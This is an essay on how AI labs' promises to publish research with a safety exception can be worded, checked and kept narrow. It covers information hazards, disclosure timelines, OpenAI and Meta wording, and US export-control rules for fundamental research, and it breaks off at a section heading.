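# How an AI lab can keep a promise to publish its research with a safety exception, and how others can check it

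## What is a conditional openness commitment, and how can its exception take over?

A conditional openness commitment is a public promise to publish research by default, with a stated safety exception that allows a lab to withhold work others could use to cause serious harm. The lab publishes finished research unless someone gives a reason to hold it back. Some companies that build advanced AI have made promises of roughly this kind since 2015.

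Open publication is a sensible goal because it lets other researchers repeat experiments and correct errors, and it helps the public benefit from the work. A safety exception is also sensible because some results would help an attacker more than anyone else. But the exception makes the promise hard to check. An outsider would have to read a paper to judge whether it was too dangerous to publish, and the exception exists to keep outsiders from reading it.

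On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They said the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards (newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers) and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not identify the affected algorithm, name anyone who would decide on later release, or give a date for it. Cryptographers elsewhere suspect a widely used technique called P-256, which neither company has confirmed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The companies may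 well be right to withhold the details, but outsiders cannot tell from the statement, because the companies could have issued much the same one if they were wrong.

### What a lab can publish or hold back

A lab can usually publish some parts of a piece of AI research and withhold others. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, lists research insights, data, models, code and user interfaces as things a lab can release separately and to different degrees. The six things that matter most for a publication promise are the existence of a result, the paper, the method, the code, the model weights and the safety findings.

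The existence of a result, meaning the fact that someone has achieved it, can be sensitive by itself because rivals and attackers learn that the effort is worth making. In the cryptography case, the two companies disclosed that they had findings but almost nothing else, and withheld even the dates.

The paper is the written account, which can be more or less detailed. A lab may redact it by removing particular passages, data or methods and publishing the rest. The method is whatever another team would need to get the same result. For work done by AI models, an advisory group of mathematicians asked labs in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to publish the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the models had tried and failed to solve. A week later, without releasing the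 model, OpenAI published a large batch of results, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with computer-checkable versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on attempted problems.

Code and weights are the parts that people can run. Partnership on AI points out that code for training a model on one graphics processor has much less potential for misuse than code that scales easily to hundreds. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A promise to "open source" technology is chiefly about code and weights, while a promise to "publish" is chiefly about papers and methods, so a company can fully keep one promise while doing nothing about the other.

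Safety findings are results about how models misbehave and how to prevent it. They help other developers protect their own systems, but some also show attackers what to exploit, and some embarrass the company that made the model. Many go unpublished for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's *Hello World* introduced an alignment research blog for sharing "work that otherwise wouldn't have been published", including sketches and notes that fall short of a full paper. Withholding should therefore be defined broadly as keeping back all or part of a finished piece of research, or delaying it, for any reason. When a lab doesn't publish something, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the reason was danger or something else.

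Publishing only part of the research can also expose the part withheld. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organization that publishes the portions it believes harmless, and a student then uses them to reconstruct the rest.

### How companies have worded the promise

OpenAI has written more versions of this promise than most labs, and they differ a good deal. In its certificate of incorporation of December 8, 2015, filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, the new nonprofit promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate's sentence doesn't define "applicable", so danger, cost or convenience could each count as a reason not to open-source. The launch announcement of the same month, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", but this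 wording didn't require them to publish.

The most useful wording is on an early, undated mission page, where OpenAI wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It added that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". This wording permits withholding for safety and forbids it for private benefit. The prohibition is valuable because it rules out the motive that a safety exception could most easily hide. OpenAI left the details of the formal processes for later.

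The publishing passage in OpenAI's 2018 Charter no longer named a forbidden reason for withholding research. It said that OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important, which separates safety findings from other research. The prediction of reduced publishing is an odd commitment because a company can fulfil it by publishing less each year.

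OpenAI still linked to the Charter from its website in October 2026, but by then it had also issued a newer set of principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed five, none of which is a promise to publish research. He did promise that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". That would be useful, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times across nine annual tax filings, and that the last version dropped every reference to safety. OpenAI replied that it had changed the words to serve the same goal. Even if that is true, anyone who wants to hold the company to its promise has to know which version was in force when it withheld the work.

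Meta built much of its reputation in AI on releasing model weights. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a shift that might precede a retreat from openness. A year later, Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). Meta could have taken either course without breaking its 2025 promise, because being careful is compatible with releasing everything or nothing.

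AI companies' formal safety policies do not fill the gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Eleven of the twelve policies include measures to stop outsiders from obtaining model weights, but rules on when to publish research are not among the nine common elements METR identified. The joint cryptography statement does not supply such a rule either, since it announces a decision about one set of findings without setting a rule for later ones.

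The table compares the passages on publication and withholding by four features that would let someone check them.

| Text | Ground for withholding | Who decides | Time limit | Record of what is withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, certificate (2015) | None beyond "when applicable" | Nobody named | None | None |
| OpenAI, early mission page | Safety concerns; private benefit ruled out | Nobody named; "formal processes" to follow | None | None |
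| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Safety and security concerns | Nobody named | None | None |
| Meta, Zuckerberg's statement (2025) | Novel safety concerns | The company | None | None |
| Altman, principles (2026) | No promise to publish research | Not applicable | Not applicable | None; promises openness about changes to the principles |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, joint statement (2026) | Implied: weaknesses in cryptography now in use | The companies, consulting the US government | None | A public notice that the findings exist |

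### Four ways the exception grows

An exception has taken over once a lab publishes only what it would have published without the promise and cites danger as its reason for withholding the rest. Four weaknesses let a lab do this without breaking its promise, and the wordings above have most of them.

A vague ground for withholding research is the easiest flaw to spot. "Safety concerns" could refer to a recipe for a weapon, a result that might upset the public, or even competition. In its Charter, OpenAI worried about a race to build highly capable AI without time for precautions, and on that view almost any technique that helps a rival catch up is a safety concern. Companies can be more precise. Anthropic's policy on models, as quoted by METR, sets a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological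 or nuclear weapons. People can still argue over whether a model meets that threshold, but they are arguing about a defined ability. A precise list of dangers can also be too narrow. One drawn up around weapons might have left out a flaw in the mathematics of encryption, so a workable ground probably has to describe the kind and size of harm as well as the subject.

The exception can also take over because the people applying it gain from secrecy. Partnership on AI lists competitive advantage and risk aversion among the pressures towards closure. It also imagines a company whose restrictive release policy protects its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Even honest reviewers can withhold too much, because they will seldom hear about the loss from blocking a harmless paper but may hear a great deal about the harm from approving a dangerous one. Labs also have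 reasons to publish, such as prestige and recruitment, but these favour different work. Publishing an impressive theorem advertises the model that proved it, whereas publishing a cheaper way to train models mostly helps competitors.

A group of physicists ran into this problem in November 2026, over a hold unrelated to danger. OpenAI had given them its proofs about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, and they withheld the material while they checked its correctness and its credit to earlier work. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) still thought a short, fixed hold worthwhile, but concluded that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it", and they released everything they had left. The argument is stronger for a company with products to sell than for academics. OpenAI has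 taken a partial step by asking outside experts to advise on how to release some major results, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, but the company still decides whether to share the work in the first place.

If holds have no end date, withheld papers accumulate even when reviewers become no stricter. A lab that withholds ten papers a year will have about fifteen withheld at any time if each hold lasts eighteen months, but a hundred after ten years if no hold ends. Permanent secrecy may also be unachievable. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes an exercise held in 2019, shortly after OpenAI withheld the weights of its language model GPT-2, in which participants played a company's review panel. One consideration raised was that other labs might reach the same result within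 months or years, so it could make more sense to think about delays and what defenders can do in the meantime. Partnership on AI describes several ways to set an end: a date announced in advance, an outside event such as another group nearing the same result, or a set day for reviewing the decision. Each is a release condition, meaning a date or event, fixed when the lab withholds the work, on which it must publish or review again. Waiting "until it is safe" is not a release condition, because nobody can say when that point has been reached.

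The last weakness is the absence of any record. Without one, outsiders cannot compare what a lab withheld with what it published, and the lab itself may lose track of papers it no longer has reason to withhold. The remedy is a withholding register, a list of every withholding decision with its ground, date, decision-maker and review date. Partnership on AI suggested a similar log, in which researchers enter accepted papers whose publication they have delayed. It also suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of a withheld paper, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if the file changes. When the lab releases the paper, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the same text existed when the hash was published. Until then, the hash reveals nothing practical about the contents. For some work, the existence of the result is itself sensitive, so its entry in a public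 register would have to be very general or go to a trusted outsider instead.

Fixing one of these weaknesses also does little if the others remain. An end date has little effect if nobody has written it down, and a reader can learn only the number of holds from a register full of entries marked "safety". Any arrangement that allows secrecy as an exception therefore has to pass all four tests: a definite ground, a decision-maker who does not benefit from secrecy, an end to each hold, and a record. The US exclusion of fundamental research from export controls, the review of classified information and journals' screening of papers for misuse are useful comparisons because each is meant to keep information flowing while holding some of it back. All three have also operated long enough to show whether the exception stayed small.

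## When does withholding research make people safer?

A lab that withholds research under a safety exception assumes that secrecy will prevent more harm than it causes. To apply the exception properly, the lab has to know what kind of harm the research could do, who would gain from reading it, and how long the secret is likely to last.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of the types it describes matter most for research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, such as when an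 article singles out the most effective of many ways to do harm, so attackers don't have to search for it.

Redaction works well against a data hazard, where the danger is in specific details, but much less well against an idea hazard, where the general idea is dangerous, because the paper's abstract usually states the idea. Bostrom noted that clumsy suppression can also backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable.

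*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models could help people with little biological training perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Its researchers acknowledged that this result might attract misuse. They still published the overall figures, without operational detail, because they reasoned that concealing the result would hold back safeguards and policy. That seems right, because regulators need to know what novices can now do with these models, and the omitted detail would mainly help attackers.

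Bostrom extended the argument to competition between AI developers in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, the race between them becomes closer. If the leading developer then needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of a very advanced system is ready, it may lose its lead to a developer that skips that work. Bostrom also argued that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize advanced AI, and that it lets outsiders spot dangers the developers have missed. He therefore judged each kind of openness separately. He called sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else, but thought that sharing science and code could be harmful close to the arrival of very advanced AI.

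Like the worry about a race in OpenAI's Charter, this argument could justify withholding almost any useful advance. A lab that relies on it should therefore say so and treat it as a separate reason from misuse. Bostrom also noted that a lab has not credibly committed to sharing if it can stop at the critical moment.

### Who gains more from publication

Publishing research can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that whether it helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. The paper considers only the effect on deliberate misuse. Research that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic value.

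Shevlane and Dafoe's first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. If they would, secrecy mostly keeps it from defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude one version of this argument, that another research group will publish the result soon, because every group could say the same. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good way to set a norm, but a reviewer still has to estimate when others will publish, because withholding a result stops protecting people once it is published elsewhere.

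The next factor is whether attackers can use what they read. They may lack the skill to understand it, or the equipment and other knowledge needed to apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can apply a result but could not discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe described as being in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new insight helps highly skilled attackers who nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

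Publication protects people only if defenders can act on it. They may already know about the danger, or there may be no good defence. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, for example, does not help anyone build a better bunker. Even a good fix can be slow or costly to spread. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the master-key system in each building. Software makers, by contrast, can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought that disclosing software flaws usually helped defenders, at least after the maker had had time to prepare a patch.

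They expected publishing AI research to help defenders less than publishing software flaws does, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their evidence was a set of examples from 2019 and earlier, and the argument is weaker for AI research about software, where fixes can spread quickly.

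### What newer tests add

AI systems can now both attack and repair software, so researchers can directly measure part of the balance between attack and defense. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on both tasks in five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions that the models could have memorized. The agents scored higher at repair in two environments and at attack in three. The paper also tested three systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. One system exploited 201 and repaired 178, and another exploited 167 and repaired 120. The third exploited 161 and repaired 175, a difference that could be due to chance.

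The results also varied by type of flaw. In 20 cases where a program kept using memory it had already released, one system succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs. In two sets of cryptographic tasks, repair succeeded more often than attack. In 92 of 524 tests where a repair stopped the original attack, a different attack still worked. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well and scored attack and repair by different criteria, so their figures do not show which is easier in cybersecurity generally. But the figures are evidence against deciding what to publish by field alone. A lab that has found a flaw can have its own models attack and repair it before deciding what to publish.

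AI also moves both edges of the Goldilocks zone. It lets less skilled people apply a published result, which makes publication more dangerous, and it lets more people discover the result independently, which makes withholding less useful. Bagnall (2026) described both effects in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, based on his work on Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. He wrote that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs now arrive in more than one report, and that language models make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement.

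### How long a secret lasts

Suppose that other people rediscover a withheld result at a constant rate, and that the median time to rediscovery is six months. The chance that it is still secret after *t* months is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6. The result therefore has a 25% chance of staying secret until defenders finish a repair that takes 12 months, and about a 71% chance if the repair takes three months. The table shows how much this chance depends on both the repair time and the median rediscovery time.

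| Time needed for repair | Median rediscovery 12 months | Median rediscovery 6 months | Median rediscovery 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 89% | 71% |
| 3 months | 84% | 71% | 35% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 2% |

A hold can still be useful if the secret has only a 25% chance of lasting the full year. With a six-month median, the secret would last for an average of about six and a half of the 12 months, and defenders could use that time to work on a repair. If nobody is working on one, the lab has only postponed the harm, so a lab that withholds research needs a plan for using the time.

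Many researchers seem to withhold work without a plan to reduce the risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of the 27 that withheld their code or prompts, only four reported a flaw to someone, controlled access to their materials or gave defenders specific advice. Four of the 27 that released everything also took at least one of these steps. A plan can be quite simple. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

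Security teams have started to shorten their holds for the reason the table suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the normal period before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company said it was seeing more rediscovery, and it kept an exception for systems that take longer to repair, such as critical infrastructure. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws, will move from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that an immediate cut would have exposed users while software makers were still improving their repair processes. She also rejected severity as a basis for disclosure deadlines, because it affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely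 attackers are to find it. Likewise, a more dangerous research result may justify more effort on defence, but the danger does not make it stay secret longer.

The time needed for repair has changed less. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI's effect on work with software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from a programme that gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest, though they don't prove, that many companies work to whatever deadline they have. Google's Chrome browser team was faster, taking 16 to 26 days in 2026 to fix flaws that outside reports said an AI system had found.

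The calculation is uncertain, partly because nobody knows the median for a result that only one lab has found. Duplicate reports give a rough guide. If a third of Samba's bugs had attracted a second report within 90 days, the median would be about five months. But Bagnall didn't say how long the second reports took to arrive, and attackers who find a bug don't report it. The rate is also unlikely to be constant. It probably jumps when a more capable model becomes available, and a lab that withholds a discovery but releases the model that made it may enable others to repeat the discovery. In April 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted Willy Tarreau as saying that the Linux kernel's security list was now receiving duplicate reports of bugs from different people every day, which had never happened before.

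An announcement can also speed up rediscovery. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a patch for discussion and saw probes for the flaw within about ten minutes, as Willison (2026) reported in August. Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw when given only a rough idea of it, according to Schneier (2026) in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. If an announcement cuts the median time to rediscovery from six months to two, the chance of finishing a three-month repair before rediscovery falls from 71% to 35%. A hint about new mathematics may help less than a hint about a bug, but a lab should consider this risk before announcing even that a result exists, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptography findings in December 2026.

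Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. The Linux security team had planned to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret until May 12, 2026, but it became public on May 7 after a developer worked out a related attack from public code changes, according to Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure*. Silvanovich now assumes, as a rough model, that attackers can use a flaw as soon as its patch appears. The repair time in the calculation should therefore run until users have installed the fix. *SoK* found no noticeable shortening of the time between disclosure and known attacks, which weighs somewhat against this assumption. However, it relied on a US government list that includes a flaw only after reliable evidence of an attack, so it could have missed attacks that went unnoticed.

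The model also assumes that every rediscovery ends the secret, but a second responsible lab might keep the result private too, and the protection would continue. This matters most when there is no good defence against misuse of the knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more lethal. The benefit of withholding such knowledge is the delay itself, so the lab needs to review regularly whether it is still secret, rather than set a schedule for repairs.

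### The case against withholding

Secrecy reduces scrutiny because outsiders cannot correct a result they haven't seen. Bostrom thought developers would find it easier to fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) made a similar point about computer security, where giving outside researchers access has helped make products more robust. Secrecy can also leave policymakers without the evidence they need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that legal limits, classified data and fear of spreading harmful information have left a gap in the evidence on AI's biological and chemical risks. A lab can reply that it can have selected experts check the work privately and give the details to vetted applicants. That should catch many technical errors, but experts chosen by the lab may be less inclined than strangers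 to challenge the decision to withhold.

Withholding research harms defence more when many people need to act. If one company can fix the problem for everyone, the lab can warn it privately with little harm to defence, but a private warning will miss most of the organizations when thousands have to change their systems. Supporters of secrecy can fairly answer that publication doesn't automatically produce defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argued that attack papers are easier to publish because one successful attack is a clear result, while a defence has to withstand every attack the researchers try. But this is a better reason to fund defensive work than to withhold attack research from the people who would develop defences.

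Withholding a result also concentrates power in whoever holds it. The holder can use it, trade on it or decide who else may know. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's observation that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders. But publication gives power to attackers too, and nobody can undo it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argued that AI systems which produce new knowledge rapidly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. A lab can always publish later, so a short hold is reasonable when the danger is uncertain and reviewers are still learning more. This argument cannot justify an indefinite hold, because it would apply equally to every paper at any time.

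Bostrom also warned that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that convenient exceptions can weaken them, a harm that can't be seen in any single decision. A lab that has withheld ten papers will probably find it easier to withhold an eleventh. To keep such exceptions from becoming "a cover for selective opacity", *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposed that a committee review each one and include a safety reviewer who has no connection to the study.

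### What a reviewer should be able to answer

Before agreeing to withhold research, a reviewer should have written answers to these questions:

1. Which part is dangerous: particular data, the method, or the fact that the result exists? Could the lab publish the rest without revealing it?
2. Who could use the result but could not find it themselves, and what else would they need?
3. How soon are others likely to find it, and what evidence supports that estimate?
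4. Who can reduce the harm, have they been told, and what will they do with the time?
5. When will the fix reach the people at risk? If there is no fix, what does delay achieve?
6. Would announcing the result, or releasing the model that found it, bring rediscovery forward?
7. Who will check the work while it is secret, and does the lab gain anything else from the secrecy?

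## How does the US exclusion for fundamental research keep its exception narrow?

US export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen in a US laboratory can count as an export, so a university might need a government licence before a foreign student could join a project. The fundamental research exclusion removes that requirement if the researchers intend to publish their results and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. An official can apply this test mostly by reading contracts, without judging how dangerous a paper is. Outsiders cannot check that judgement when an AI lab withholds a paper.

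### From the Corson report to a presidential directive

In the early 1980s, some US officials wanted tighter controls on open research because they feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American science. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academies panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but mostly by routes such as equipment purchases and espionage. The panel found no documented example, among the serious losses it examined closely, that resulted directly from open scientific communication.

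The panel acknowledged that Soviet agents might still be targeting universities. It worried more about practical know-how, such as the steps for manufacturing a chip, than about published papers, because people mostly acquire know-how by working alongside those who have it. It also thought secrecy would slow American research. It cited the benefits of freely releasing information about transistors in the early 1950s, which helped the United States take the lead in electronics.

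The panel recommended leaving every area of university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
- It has direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
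- The United States is the only source, or any other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel advised the government to consider classifying research, or formally making it secret, if it was likely to produce military products soon. The panel also allowed a small "gray area" for work that met all four criteria but didn't warrant classification. An agency could receive a manuscript when the publisher did and take 60 days to request changes, but could not order them. The government would have to record such restrictions and count them regularly.

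President Reagan adopted a simpler rule three years later. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, made it government policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it. Before awarding the money, the agency must consider whether classification is needed, and it must review its awards periodically afterwards. The directive left out the panel's gray area, but it also left out the requirement to count restrictions.

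NSDD-189 makes an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon identified a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The concern was reasonable because export-control laws are statutes, so an agency that could not classify a piece of research might still restrict it as an export. The directive therefore needs a matching exclusion in the export rules.

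### The test in the export rules

The Commerce Department's rules cover civilian technology and technology with both civilian and military uses. The relevant provision is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Applying it takes four steps:

1. Check that the work is research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly.
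2. Check that the researchers intend to publish the results. Their intention is enough even if no journal accepts the paper, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.
3. Check that they are free to publish, and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.
4. If anyone reviews the work before publication, check that the rules permit that kind of review.

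The rules permit three kinds of pre-publication review. A review to protect patent rights may delay publication only temporarily. A sponsor may check that a paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may use their own review systems for their scientists. The limit on sponsors is especially useful because it lets a company protect the data it contributed without giving it a veto over publishing what the researchers discovered.

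Researchers who accept any other restriction on publication lose the exclusion until every restriction has expired or been lifted. For government-funded work, a specific national security control also suspends the exclusion. Examples include an agency's right to refuse publication and a ban on foreign participants. A general reminder that the government could classify the work is not a specific control, so an official can't end the exclusion just by expressing concern.

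A separate provision, the eCFR's *Published*, covers material that is already public, including anything posted on an open website without restrictions on sharing it. It has two narrow exceptions. One keeps some published encryption software under control. The other does the same for files posted online that someone can load directly into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. The firearms exception is a good model for a safety exception because it specifies the object, the file format and the use. A reader can tell whether a file falls under it without estimating how much harm it might do.

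The State Department's rules for military technology are stricter. They limit the fundamental research exclusion to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, according to the text reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. A university loses the exclusion if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes government money that comes with specific controls on who may see the results.

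### What a researcher gives up by accepting secrecy

If research loses the exclusion, the export rules can apply to it. Whether researchers then need a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. Even the possibility of needing a licence can be a serious burden for a university with many foreign students.

The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a report for two associations of research universities, gives the example of a professor doing basic research on remote sensing. The Defense Department offers a contract that forbids the release of any unclassified information about the project without an official's written approval. If the university signs, the work no longer qualifies as fundamental research, and the university needs a State Department licence before sharing the technical data with foreign students. Getting a licence can take from a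 few weeks to years. Some universities have persuaded the Defense Department to delete the clause, usually by giving it 30 days to review and comment on a paper.

This arrangement makes restrictions on publication visible and gives the university a reason to resist them. Someone has to propose the restriction in writing, and someone at the university has to accept it, knowing what the university will lose. The weakness is that the university bears most of the loss, while the official who inserted the clause loses little unless the university turns the project down.

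### How restrictions returned

Brickley reported in *Contract conflicts* that before the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Duke University saw about one government contract a year that required pre-publication review of fundamental research. Afterwards, universities resisted new restrictions more often. Some agencies used the label "sensitive but unclassified" for information they wanted to protect without classifying it. This brought back a gray area, but without the Corson panel's four criteria or its ban on ordering changes.

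The government was not required to count the restrictions, so the university associations COGR and AAU did. They surveyed the same 20 universities twice and published the second survey's results in *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008).

| Type of clause | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on publication | 105 | 91 |
| Restrictions on foreign participants | 29 | 26 |
| Explicit export-control terms | Negligible | 26 |
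| Other limits on access or sharing | 4 | 37 |
| **Total** | **138** | **180** |

The number of restrictions on publication fell slightly between the surveys, but newer kinds of clause raised the total. The associations acknowledged that some of the rise may reflect better reporting. The surveys also counted clauses rather than the share of all awards that contained them. The surveys are good evidence that restrictions persisted despite NSDD-189 and took new forms, but weaker evidence that research was becoming more restricted overall.

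Many of the clauses came from people with no particular reason to think the research was dangerous. In the first survey, 82 of the 138 clauses reached universities through companies that had federal contracts and passed the terms on. COGR and AAU also described contracting officers who did not understand the rules well and added restrictions to protect themselves. One university learned a year into a military research project that the funding agency wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information.

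Universities often pushed back. Of the 138 clauses in the first survey, they negotiated new wording for 60, accepted 40 as written and turned down the award in 15 cases, while 23 were still under negotiation. But resistance was uneven. The AAU/COGR Task Force found that two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 times a university accepted the Defense Department's standard disclosure clause. Negotiation was also slow, taking more than a month in 55 of the 74 cases where universities reported how long it took.

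Short reviews for limited purposes seem to have caused less trouble. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found in its *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* that 92.4% of 171 institutions allowed sponsors to delay publication in some circumstances. Only 8.8% of the 160 institutions that answered a further question knew of a sponsor exceeding the permitted delay in the previous three years, in research that was neither classified nor sensitive. Institutions may not notice every breach, but the figures suggest that a lab can allow a short patent check without letting it become a general power to withhold research.

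In June 2008, after a National Academies committee drew attention to the clauses, the Defense Department told its officials that restrictions on fundamental research should be rare and would need approval from senior leaders. It issued further guidance in May 2010, according to UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, an undated UTEP guide for researchers, describes the disclosure clause as a continuing problem for many universities.

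### From what researchers publish to whom they work with

By 2019, the government's main concern had shifted to China. The NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether some fundamental research needed tighter control. In *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), JASON found real problems, including researchers who concealed foreign commitments, but thought nobody had established how widespread they were. It recommended treating concealment as a breach of research integrity. It opposed using "controlled unclassified information", a newer label for sensitive material, to restrict areas of fundamental research. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the group wrote that controls beyond those in NSDD-189 were "neither feasible nor desirable". An appendix to JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) still considers whether the NSF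 could use the label to create new controls.

Measures adopted in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern researchers' foreign ties. NSF rules that took effect in October 2025 require institutions to run research-security programmes and document foreign affiliations, according to the American Institute of Physics. Defense legislation for fiscal 2025 and 2026 restricts funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, according to the Association of American Universities. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has barred listed Chinese military companies from its fundamental research grants and plans automated checks for foreign influence. In August 2026 it asked 30 universities to review their foreign ties, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

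These measures leave researchers free to publish but affect how they carry out their work, and NSDD-189 protects both the "conduct" and the "reporting" of fundamental research. The directive makes an exception for statutes, so Congress can impose such limits, but agencies have a weaker case for adding their own unless a statute authorizes them. Similarly, an AI lab whose promise covers only finished papers could keep it while restricting who may work on a subject or discuss it with outsiders.

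NSDD-189 appears to still be in force. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed it in November 2001, and JASON noted another official reaffirmation in 2010. There is no public sign that a later president has revoked it. The exclusion in the export rules has its own legal basis, so if a president withdrew the directive, the exclusion would remain unless the Commerce and State Departments also changed their rules.

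### When an AI lab's work qualifies

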